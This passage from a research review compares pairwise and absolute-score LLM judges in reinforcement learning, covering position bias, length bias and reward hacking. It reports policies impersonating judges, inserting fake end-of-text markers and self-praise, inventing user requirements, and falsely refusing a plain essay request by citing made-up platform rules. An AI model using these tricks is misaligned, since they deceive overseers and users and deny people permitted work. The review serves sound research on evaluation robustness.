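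The flip rates may overstate how well scoring distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but it couldn't tell the answers apart. In a second experiment by Tripathi's team, every answer followed three formatting instructions perfectly, so a tie was the correct verdict. Scores tied in 85 to 93% of cases and comparisons in only 2 to 7%, although both formats allowed ties. Scoring was right here, but GPT-5's scores also tied when the answers differed in quality. It would also help to know how many comparisons flip after a neutral rewrite.

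A third test answers part of this objection. The team paired a good answer with one that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions. Comparisons and scores both usually favored the better answer. When the worse answer also had an assertive tone, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed, so they were sensitive enough to reflect the broken instructions but were largely unaffected by the tone.

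Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already found that the better format depends on the data. They used ordinary chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark and 319 adversarial pairs from another benchmark, LLMBar. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched human preferences.

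| Judge | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing | Adversarial, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

With all four judges, comparing was more accurate than scoring on ordinary pairs and less accurate on adversarial ones, although its deficit on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to 2 with GPT-4o. On the adversarial pairs, the team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, which breaks most ties. On the ordinary pairs it used the plain score, so ties probably account for some of scoring's deficit there.

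PREPAIR, in the last column, is the team's proposed remedy. The judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to compare the two answers. Each analysis takes an extra call but can be reused in later comparisons. With GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, PREPAIR did slightly worse than plain comparison on the ordinary pairs, and with the other two judges it did about equally well.

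In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested PREPAIR again with eleven open models as judges. Plain comparison was correct on 83.1% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs but only 61.7% of the adversarial ones. PREPAIR raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 71.5% but lowered accuracy on MT-Bench by two points. Showing the judge a reference answer by GPT-4o, with instructions on how to use it, raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 74.9% and improved it on all the other datasets.

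Results on deliberate manipulation of a fixed judge also conflict. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found absolute scoring more vulnerable than pairwise comparison. Tripathi and colleagues later found that model leaderboards were easier to distort when their rankings were based on comparisons rather than scores.

### Position bias

Comparing two outputs introduces a bias that scoring cannot have, because the order in which the judge sees them can affect its verdict. Researchers measure this bias by swapping the outputs and counting how often the verdict changes. A high reversal rate alone doesn't prove bias, since a judge that chose at random would also reverse half of its verdicts.

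*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) measures random error and position bias separately in an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, that compared edited images. The model reversed 1.2% of its verdicts when it received exactly the same question twice. It reversed 45.5% when the images swapped places, so position decided nearly half of the pairs.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench as how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge tested, so asking it the same question again would not have revealed the bias.

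The same judge can have very different position biases on different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in Norman's test. But when it compared summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), its two verdicts conflicted on 908 pairs. In 794 of these it picked the summary shown second both times, and in one it picked the one shown first both times. Judges can also contradict themselves on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

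Even the layout of the prompt can affect which summary a judge prefers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, all cut to about the same length. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orders 52 times as often as it chose whichever was second, but it favoured the second when the article came last.

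Zarei's group thinks that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality. The judges were quite consistent when they did find one. If a judge named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs among three summaries, its preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) in at most 1.7% of cases. Letting the judge declare ties and having it assess both summaries on each criterion before deciding reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%. Part of that reduction comes from the ties, because calling a pair equal in both orders counts as agreement.

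Position bias looks worse in these tests than it should be in training, because a policy doesn't control where its output appears. Yu proves that if the order doesn't depend on the outputs, position bias adds noise to training but no consistent push. To check this, Yu trained LunarLander policies on comparisons with about a quarter of the verdicts reversed. With correct verdicts, the policies reached a score of 262. They still reached 250 when the errors came from position bias and 258 when they were concentrated among near-ties. When the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, including the clear ones, the score fell to 70. (A version of the method with an extra network that predicts comparisons coped with all three.)

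Absolute scores also depend on details of the judge's prompt that the policy doesn't control. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift when the prompt lists the scoring rules in a different order, labels the scores with letters instead of numbers, or includes a different reference answer.

### Length bias

Length bias is more dangerous than position bias because a policy controls how much it writes, and showing the outputs in both orders doesn't remove it. In the study by Zarei's group, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, even though the winner was only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the team equalised the lengths, the typical difference was about one word, and the longer summary won 57%.

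A longer summary may contain more useful information, so the 74% may not all be bias. Comparing judges with people gives a better estimate of the bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogues, length bias was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for model judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when a model judge picked a winner between two answers that people had rated as tied, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

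Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and the team suggests that the problem has faded in newer models. But the judges included some older models that favour long answers in other studies. GPT-4o-mini had the largest length bias in both *PRIMEAPE* and Norman's test, yet its correlation in Norman's test was only 0.010. The results probably differ because of the data or how each study measured the bias. Norman's team used a single prompt and one measure, and cautions against assuming that the problem is solved.

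Most of these studies measured length bias only in comparisons, so they can't show whether scoring would have less of it. Tripathi's experiment tested both. Making the losing answer wordier flipped 31 to 39% of comparisons and 8 to 12% of scores, depending on the judge.

### Why comparing both helps and hurts

Seeing both outputs makes small differences easier to detect. This helps when the difference affects quality and hurts when it is irrelevant. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one speech judge gave audio clips almost the same scores with or without an extra second of silence at each end. When it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the padded one only 7% of the time. The judge could detect the silence, but its scores were too coarse to reflect it.

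Thurstone's model shows how lower noise can make a biased judge less accurate. Suppose A is the better output, but the judge gives B a bonus for its confident tone. Suppose also that the random error in the judged difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 2 for scoring and 0.5 for comparing.

| A's real lead | B's undeserved bonus | A wins, scoring | A wins, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
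| 0.5 | 0 | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 16% |

The bonus is the same in both formats. Comparing is more accurate than scoring when the real lead is larger than the bonus, and less accurate when it is smaller. This fits the experiments, where comparing was more accurate on ordinary pairs and less accurate on pairs designed to mislead.

But lower noise is probably not the whole explanation. If the judge gave tone the same weight in both formats, an assertive tone should also have made the scores in Tripathi's third test less accurate, and it hardly did. Comparing seems to make the judge pay more attention to tone. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 the judge had correctly described the worse answer's flaws but chose it anyway.

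Their work on PREPAIR supports this. In one variant, the judge analyzed each answer in the same way but could see both answers while doing so. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs only from 68.0% to 68.7%, while separate analyses raised it to 78.1%. With GPT-4o, the two versions did equally well, so stronger judges may need the separation less.

A judge that is right more often on ordinary outputs can still be easier to exploit, as Lyu and colleagues found for judges of single answers. This is because random errors largely cancel out in training but biases do not.

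## When has training on comparisons reduced reward hacking?

Five research teams have each trained the same model on absolute scores and on comparisons, and all five report that comparisons worked better. The gains are often large, and two of the absolute-score runs failed badly. But nearly every team also changed the judge, for example by letting it reason before deciding or giving it more to read, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from comparing. The best test of this is an experiment with an image generator that kept the judge's scores the same and changed only how they were converted into rewards.

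### Image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight pictures per prompt. Some runs used absolute scores as rewards, from HPSv2, UnifiedReward, or HPSv2 combined with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The main run used win rates from a judge that compares two pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave no rewards in training, then checked pictures for 600 other prompts against lists of the requested details. GenEval also tests how well pictures match their prompts, and the last column comes from a model that rates how attractive pictures are.

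| Reward in training | Prompt following | GenEval | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the comparing judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

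Training with the comparing judge produced the best generator on every measure. Its pictures also kept the original style of FLUX.1-dev, while those from the HPSv2 run became oversaturated and those from the UnifiedReward run drifted towards the dark style described earlier.

The table doesn't show that drift toward darker pictures. By these measures, the UnifiedReward run improved on the untrained generator throughout. The evidence that comparisons reduced reward hacking here therefore comes from the team's published sample pictures. The numbers mostly show that the generator followed prompts better.

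A better judge could explain much of that improvement. The comparing judge, UnifiedReward-Think, writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner, while the models that supplied the absolute scores give them without written reasoning. The largest gains over the UnifiedReward run were in rendering text correctly (from 34.4 to 47.1) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1), where a judge that reasons would presumably catch more mistakes. A run in which UnifiedReward-Think scores each picture alone would help separate the effect of the better judge from the effect of comparison.

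### Same scores, different reward

Wang's team ran a different control, the fifth row of the table, that took its win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores. The reward model was the same as in the run above it, so only the objective changed. The dark drift became much weaker. The team concludes that a significant part of the instability comes from maximising scores, not just from flaws in the reward model. It recommends win rates to anyone who has only absolute scores.

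However, this change did little on the benchmarks. It raised prompt following by 0.7 points, which is 12% of the gap between training on UnifiedReward's scores and training with the comparing judge. On GenEval, it accounted for 26% of the gap. The rest of the gain came with the new judge. The 0.7 points could be partly chance, since the paper reports two different results for the untrained generator, 61.30 and 60.97, and only one run for each reward.

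The experiment also counts against the team's own explanation, the illusory advantage, which blames reward hacking on tiny score gaps that group normalisation enlarges. Win rates computed from the same scores enlarge tiny gaps too, and often more. Suppose four pictures score 0.95, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.85:

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.34 |
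| 0.87 | −0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.86 | −0.57 | −0.45 |
| 0.85 | −0.82 | −1.34 |

The second and fourth pictures' scores differ by only 0.02 points. Their advantages differ by 0.50 when calculated from scores and by 1.79 when calculated from win rates. If magnifying tiny gaps caused the drift, win rates should have made it worse.

Win rates do reduce the influence of a picture that scores far above the others. If unusually dark pictures got unusually high scores, ranking would weaken the incentive to produce them. But the darkest picture would still come first in its group, so ranking would probably slow the drift towards dark pictures without removing its cause, much as the sigmoid used by Fu and colleagues mainly delayed the damage.

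 The HPSv2 run, which collapsed outright, would have been a harder test for win rates, but the team did not repeat it with them.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparing judge's verdicts at random. Prompt following fell only to 67.92, well above every run with absolute scores. Random reversals largely average out in training, though, so this result is weak evidence about a judge with a consistent bias. In another small experiment, they added CLIP's absolute score to the win rates. Prompt following rose slightly to 70.02, attractiveness fell from 6.52 to 6.44, and the pictures showed no obvious reward hacking, so a reward can evidently include an absolute score without bringing the drift back.

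### Creative writing

*Writing-Zero* reports the clearest collapse of a run trained on absolute scores. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base and an in-house model that they had already fine-tuned, each once on absolute scores with GRPO and once on comparisons with an answer chosen at random from the group as the anchor. Early in the absolute-score run, Qwen3-32B-Base's answers became largely unreadable.

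| Starting model | Reward | In-house test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Untrained | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base | Absolute scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | Comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | Untrained | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned | Absolute scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, both models score higher when trained with absolute scores. Jia's team discounts the 8.87 as a product of reward hacking, which is reasonable because a benchmark that gives its top mark to gibberish isn't measuring good writing. The team reports no such collapse for the fine-tuned model, where the difference is only 0.09 points. The in-house test uses a separate reward model that the team trained on human preferences for its 211 test prompts. That model also gives absolute scores, so its format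 doesn't inherently favour a policy trained on comparisons.

Training on comparisons also kept answers close to their length before reinforcement learning and nearly eliminated self-praise. On an internal set of writing prompts, the base model trained on absolute scores wrote answers with a mean length of 1,872, including 417 spent explaining how well the answer met the request. With comparisons, the mean length was 1,292, including 58 of such explanation. The fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning had a mean length of 1,251, including 125 of explanation.

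For example, one prompt asked the fine-tuned models for a text message comforting a heartbroken friend through food metaphors. The model trained on absolute scores wrote the message, then analyzed its own metaphors and their effect. The model trained on comparisons wrote only the message. But when another prompt asked for a farewell card for a cat of fifteen years, both models added notes on their design choices.

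The result is surprising because the comparing judge was less accurate than the scalar model (the reward model that gives absolute scores). On pairs of creative texts, where chance is 50%, the comparing judge agreed with the human preference 57.5% of the time and the scalar model 64.7%. On everyday messages and posts, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The team had stopped training the comparing judge early because its training program was by then discarding more than 95% of the examples as too easy or too hard.

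The scalar model may be accurate partly because it scores longer texts higher. If longer texts often won in the human data, this bias would improve the model's accuracy on test pairs, but it would then lead the policy to write ever longer texts. Jia and colleagues did not test how much the model's scores depended on length.

Human evaluators also preferred the model trained on comparisons, but only slightly. On 166 prompts, they judged the fine-tuned model trained on comparisons better than its counterpart trained on absolute scores 28 times, worse 18 times and equal 120 times. If there were no difference between the two, a split at least this uneven among the 46 decided cases would still occur about 18% of the time. The same comparison-trained model did much better against the model it started from, winning 47 times and losing 13. Nobody reports a human evaluation of the two base models,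 where the difference was largest.

Several other things differed between the runs. The comparing judge writes its own criteria and a critique before it gives scores, while the scalar model outputs only a number. The comparing judge's instructions also include a relevance criterion that directly penalises padding by taking off points for unnecessary information. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 pairs, and the comparing judge on a filtered set of about 10,000 writing pairs. The learning rule also changed, from GRPO's normalised scores to +1 or −1 based on a comparison with a random anchor.

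The team could easily have separated these by comparing the scalar model's scores with the score of a random anchor and giving +1 or −1 accordingly, much as Wang's team turned UnifiedReward's scores into win rates. If that had also prevented the gibberish, the learning rule would explain the improvement.

### Reasoning and general skills

ByteDance's experiment is the largest of the five. Xu and colleagues trained an in-house 70-billion-parameter model with PPO, once using a scalar reward model and once using the probability of beating a fixed anchor as the reward. On the company's internal tests, the model trained on comparisons scored 52.3 overall, against 50.9 for the one trained on scalar rewards. It gained 2.4 points in reasoning, 3.0 in language tasks and 2.5 on long texts, while science and mathematics fell by 0.4. On eight public benchmarks the average rose by about one point. The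 largest gains were on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that needs little outside knowledge (50.2 to 54.2), and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (52.1 to 55.1). One coding benchmark fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

Xu's team attributes the better reasoning mainly to less reward hacking. They argue that comparing an answer with an anchor makes the policy less likely to optimise irrelevant details. This is plausible, but they did not measure reward hacking directly. They could have checked the explanation by plotting each run's reward and benchmark results over time. It would have real support if the scalar reward kept rising after the results had peaked and the pairwise reward did not.

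There are at least two other candidates. The comparing judge was more accurate on the company's own test pairs, at 69.5% against 65.8% on familiar kinds of prompts and 74.4% against 70.9% on unfamiliar ones. The other candidate is PPO's extra network, which could read the anchor in the pairwise run. On a smaller model, giving the network that access raised reasoning by 2.7 points, about as much as the whole gain in the main experiment. (Without the anchor it had a harder prediction to make, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

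The anchor is one of the starting model's own answers, so it can be wrong, even though Xu and colleagues call it the "ground truth". A wrong anchor can still help a judge detect that two answers disagree, but it can't help the judge determine which one is right.

An anchor of the wrong strength can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. *QUEST* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions and write reports, first used a judge to score each report against a rubric. About half the scores were close to the maximum. *QUEST* then switched to win, tie or loss against a report from a stronger model, but the agent lost nearly every time, so the reward was almost always zero. Neither version could guide training, so *QUEST* had to design a more graded comparison.

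### Agents that plan and research

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues report the largest difference between training on scores and training on comparisons. Before reinforcement learning, their trip-planning agent won 16.4% of the time against plans from stronger commercial models. Its win rate was still 16.4% after training on absolute scores with GRPO, and 17.2% with GSPO, a related method. Training on comparisons from a seeded knockout tournament raised it to 41.8%.

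The GRPO agent neither improved nor got worse, so noisy scores are a more likely explanation than reward hacking. On this task, *ArenaRL* therefore mainly supports the claim that comparisons give a clearer signal.

A second task, writing research reports, comes closer to showing a reduction in reward hacking. An agent sometimes runs out of room before writing an answer. The starting model finished 32% of its reports, the GRPO agent 17% and the agent trained on comparisons 99%. Zhang's team suggests that absolute scores are prone to rewarding length. If the GRPO agent stopped finishing reports because it had learned to search and write more for a higher score, that would be reward hacking. The reported win rates, 64.3% for comparisons and 25.2% for GRPO, cover only finished reports, so they understate the difference.

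The team used the same judge model, Qwen3-Max, and the same rubrics for both rewards, so the comparison is better matched than in the experiments above. But the judge was given only the final answer for absolute scoring, while in the tournament it was also given the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The final evaluation covered the reasoning and tool calls too, so the agents trained on absolute scores were tested partly on things their judge had never been given.

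Qwen3-Max was again one of the two models in the final evaluation, this time making comparisons, so the trained agent may have done well partly by learning to produce outputs that Qwen3-Max favors. To address this, the team compared the model evaluators' judgments with people's and found agreement in 73.9% of cases. This is reassuring about the evaluators in general, but separate agreement rates for each training method would be more so, because reward hacking would produce disagreement mainly on the trained agent's outputs.

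The win rate of the agent trained on comparisons also rose with the number of outputs per prompt, from 20.8% with two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. In a group of two, group normalisation turns any two unequal scores into advantages of +1 and −1, just as a comparison does. The two kinds of reward can then differ only in which output the judge prefers and how often it scores them as tied. With groups of two, the agent trained on comparisons gained 4.4 points over its starting model, but the team ran no absolute-score agent at that group size.

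Zhang and colleagues also trained a writing model, which makes no tool calls, so the baseline's judge missed less. Averaged over three benchmarks, the starting model scored 72.2, the model trained with GRPO 73.6 and the model trained on comparisons 80.3. On WritingBench, one of the three, the model trained on comparisons scored about 77.5 and the GRPO model 70.2. WritingBench favoured absolute scores in *Writing-Zero* and gave gibberish its highest mark, so its results are weak evidence for either method.

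### Driving videos

The most closely matched comparison of two separately trained judges comes from *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated traffic. The method generates videos of rare and dangerous events, such as a car spinning on the spot or rolling over. No real footage of these edited scenes exists to learn from, so the team improved the generator by reinforcement learning, with a judge that evaluates cropped pictures of the vehicles.

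The team made its own preference pairs to train the judge. The generator draws each video over a rough 3D sketch of the scene, and the vehicles look worse when it gets the sketch for only every second or fourth frame, so the team labeled the version with sketches for more frames as better. Two judges used the same frozen image network. One looked at both pictures together and picked the better one, while the other scored each picture alone. On test pairs, the comparing judge was right 95% of the time and the scoring judge 91%.

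The team then trained the generator with each judge on the same five scenarios for 200 steps. The two runs are compared only through published pictures. In these, training on absolute scores improved the vehicles slightly and sometimes produced artefacts that the team attributes to reward hacking, while training on win rates gave the vehicles more convincing shapes, textures and lighting.

The study includes a progress curve only for the run with win rates. The curve rises steadily, but it plots how often the training judge preferred the trained generator's vehicles to the original generator's. As the best-of-n example showed, a win rate based on a judge's own preferences can keep rising while quality falls.

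The scoring judge also had a handicap unrelated to scoring pictures one at a time. Its scores had to lie between 0 and 1, and training used the Bradley-Terry sigmoid to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. The largest possible difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the judge could never give a picture more than about a 73% chance of being the better one. The comparing judge had no such limit, and a win counted only if its probability was at least 85%, which excluded close calls. A fairer test would have used a scoring judge without the limit and with a similar rule for small differences.

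Two hundred steps may also be too few to show whether a run will eventually fail. Wang's HPSv2 run collapsed at around step 160, but in *DiT-Reward* (2026), image generators trained on absolute scores from two different reward models showed visible reward hacking only at around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and invented details piled up.

### Separating the comparison from the judge

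Comparisons also tend to require more judge calls. *RankBuffer* (2026), which tests several of these methods on open-ended writing, uses eight judge calls to score eight outputs once each. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, and three random knockout tournaments take 21. With a language model as the judge, some of the benefit of comparing may come from asking more often, because repeated judgements average out random error. Scoring each output three times and using the mean would take about as many calls as the tournaments, but none of the five studies did this for its absolute-score baseline.

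Ranking can also make a policy learn the judge's preferences faster. *GOPO* (2026) trains on the ranks of rewards instead of their sizes. Its policies had a higher mean reward than GRPO's throughout training, on both training and validation prompts, and reached higher benchmark scores at earlier checkpoints. This is a clear advantage when the judge is good, but the policy would also learn to exploit a flawed judge sooner. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a policy trained on comparisons did exploit its judge faster when the baseline used the same number of judgements.

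Together, the favourable studies give good reason to replace a scalar reward model with a judge that reasons and compares. *Writing-Zero* is the strongest evidence, because its scalar run produced gibberish and its comparison run did not, even though the comparing judge was less accurate on test pairs. The evidence that comparison helps by itself is mostly that one image generator drifted less. None of the five studies had the same judge score outputs in one run and compare them in another, with the same information and number of calls, while an independent gold judge tracked both policies.

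## When do policies exploit pairwise judges?

In mathematics, a policy learned to exploit pairwise comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions. In general instruction-following, policies exploited both formats, and training with the pairwise judge that was most accurate on test pairs produced a policy that also deceived other evaluators.

### Choosing between two solutions

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, which imitates a future in which an older model supervises a newer one. The team used an answer key to measure accuracy but not to compute the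 reward.

In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the pairwise version, the judge read two of the policy's solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The chosen solution got a reward of 1 and the other got 0. The team hoped the judge would be harder to fool with a wrong solution if it also saw a correct one.

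Instead, the policy exploited the pairwise judge faster. The team thinks this happened because comparisons train a policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, and the judge prefers some solutions for reasons other than correctness.

The team calls this test preliminary. They used all the problems for training, leaving none for validation, and did not study the resulting solutions in detail. But the comparison with the baseline was fair in that both runs used the same number of judgements, because the team cut the baseline from eight votes per solution to seven.

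In the baseline runs, the policy learned to exploit such a judge by writing comments that impersonated it, using authoritative language and declaring problems flawed. About 90% of the policy's solutions contained impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

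Forcing a judge to pick a winner may reward features other than correctness, even if the judge always recognises a correct answer. When both solutions are correct or both are wrong, the judge must choose on some other ground, such as tone or layout, and the winner still gets the full reward. A judge of single solutions can accept both or reject both. Suppose the policy solves 70% of problems and all of them are equally hard. Two solutions to the same problem are then both correct 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so correctness can decide only 42% of pairs. The share is lower if difficulty varies. If the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its accuracy is still 70%, but only about 30% of pairs contain exactly one correct solution.

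This can do harm because real judges make mistakes. A style that wins when both answers are right or both are wrong will also sometimes win with a wrong answer against a correct one. If the judge always put correctness first, there would be little harm, because the policy could improve its style but would gain nothing by giving up a correct answer.

### A critic instead of a rival

In the study's main experiment, the judge also read a second text, a critique rather than another solution. The same policy model wrote the solution and the critique in separate roles. The judge still voted on whether the solution was correct, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

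With the critic, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, whereas in the baseline it fell as the reward kept rising. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions.

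A critic has a reason to point out the solver's mistakes, while a rival solution may contain the same mistake or not expose it. But critics can exploit judges too. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. The team had to cap critiques at 50 to 150 words, and thinks critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

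### A judge that is right 90% of the time

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested both formats on general instructions, which have no answer key. They adapted the gold-judge design from Gao's 2022 experiments:

1. The gold judge, an open model called gpt-oss-120b, evaluates a large set of existing outputs.
2. The team trains smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those evaluations.
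3. A policy trains against one of the smaller judges.
4. The gold judge evaluates the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The same model defines quality in the first and last steps, so a policy that does well only with the smaller judge must be exploiting a difference between that judge and the larger model.

Some of the smaller judges gave their verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. The team trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to bring their verdicts closer to the gold judge's.

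When judges gave absolute scores from 0 to 9, policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed this and let gold scores peak higher. A KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the training judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each prompt.

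The team also trained two pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. Each output's reward was its win rate against the other outputs in its group, as in *Pref-GRPO*. The policy severely exploited the judge that didn't reason, even though that judge picked the same winner as the gold judge in 90.0% of test pairs.

The judge was trained on outputs from other language models, and those outputs contained few attempts to manipulate a judge. Its 10% error rate is therefore weak evidence of how accurately it judged what the policy wrote later in training. The pairwise judge in *Writing-Zero* was far less accurate on its own test pairs, yet the policy trained against it did not collapse.

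The reasoning pairwise judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs. The gold judge rated the policy trained with this pairwise judge highly, as it did the policies trained on absolute scores from reasoning judges. By the usual test, these runs show no reward hacking, because the training reward and the gold judge's evaluation rose together.

### Outputs that deceive the gold judge

When Liu and colleagues read what the policies had written, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge as well.

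One prompt asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy trained on absolute scores refused, claiming that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays. It then added a false marker for the end of its response, followed by a note that the refusal was correct and invented rules prohibiting exactly this request. The gold judge treated the invented rules as real and gave the output a 9, the highest possible score. The team found the same strategy in more than 100 outputs that it inspected. The judge's instructions already included a warning about outputs designed to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the instructions did not help.

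The policy trained on comparisons wrote answers instead of refusing. It surrounded them with fake end-of-text markers and with repeated claims about how good they were. It also restated the user's request, adding requirements that its answer met.

These tricks worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. It was the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that scores a model by comparing its answers with those of a fixed opponent, whose score is set at 50. One part of the benchmark covers creative writing, and the other covers hard prompts, mostly in programming and mathematics. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

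| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on absolute scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Both trained policies came from a small model released in 2024. Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 with almost nine times as many parameters, scored 8.2 on the hard prompts, so it is not credible that a policy trained from the small model scored 86.2 without exploiting the judge. Without the correction for style, the policy trained on comparisons scored 99.2 and 97.2, well above o3.

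On hard prompts, the policy trained on comparisons scored more than twice as high as the one trained on absolute scores. The benchmark also uses comparisons, so the first policy's tricks may have suited the format better. But the first policy was trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge and the second with a 4-billion-parameter one, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone. The absolute-score result also depended on the starting model. Two Qwen policies trained in the same way scored much lower on the benchmark.

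Reasoning alone did not produce this deception. When the team trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, policies exploited those judges but did not fool the gold judge. The two kinds of 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, scoring 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The deception probably arose because judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning also picked up its weaknesses, so policies that learned to exploit those judges could also exploit the gold judge.

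### Requirements the user never set

Invented requirements are especially effective in a comparison because they can also make the rival output look worse. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request, which biased it towards the output that contained them.

If a user asks for a poem about the sea, a policy might claim in its output that the poem must have twelve lines and mention a lighthouse, then write one that meets both requirements. A judge that reads only this output may give it extra credit for following instructions. If the judge also reads a poem from an output that invents no requirements, it may mark that poem down for having no lighthouse.

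Suppose the honest poem deserves an 8 and the policy's poem a 6. If the invented requirements raise the policy's poem by one point, it still loses 7 to 8. If they also lower the honest poem by two points, the policy's poem wins 7 to 6.

Comparisons cancel an error that raises both scores equally. But when one output changes how the judge reads the other, the error raises one score and lowers the other, so both effects widen the gap. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this error, because it gives each output a single score that doesn't depend on the opponent. A judge that scores outputs separately avoids the problem, because one output can't affect how it reads another. Analysing each answer separately before comparing them, as PREPAIR does, should make this exploit harder, but Liu's team didn't test this.

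### The strength of the judge

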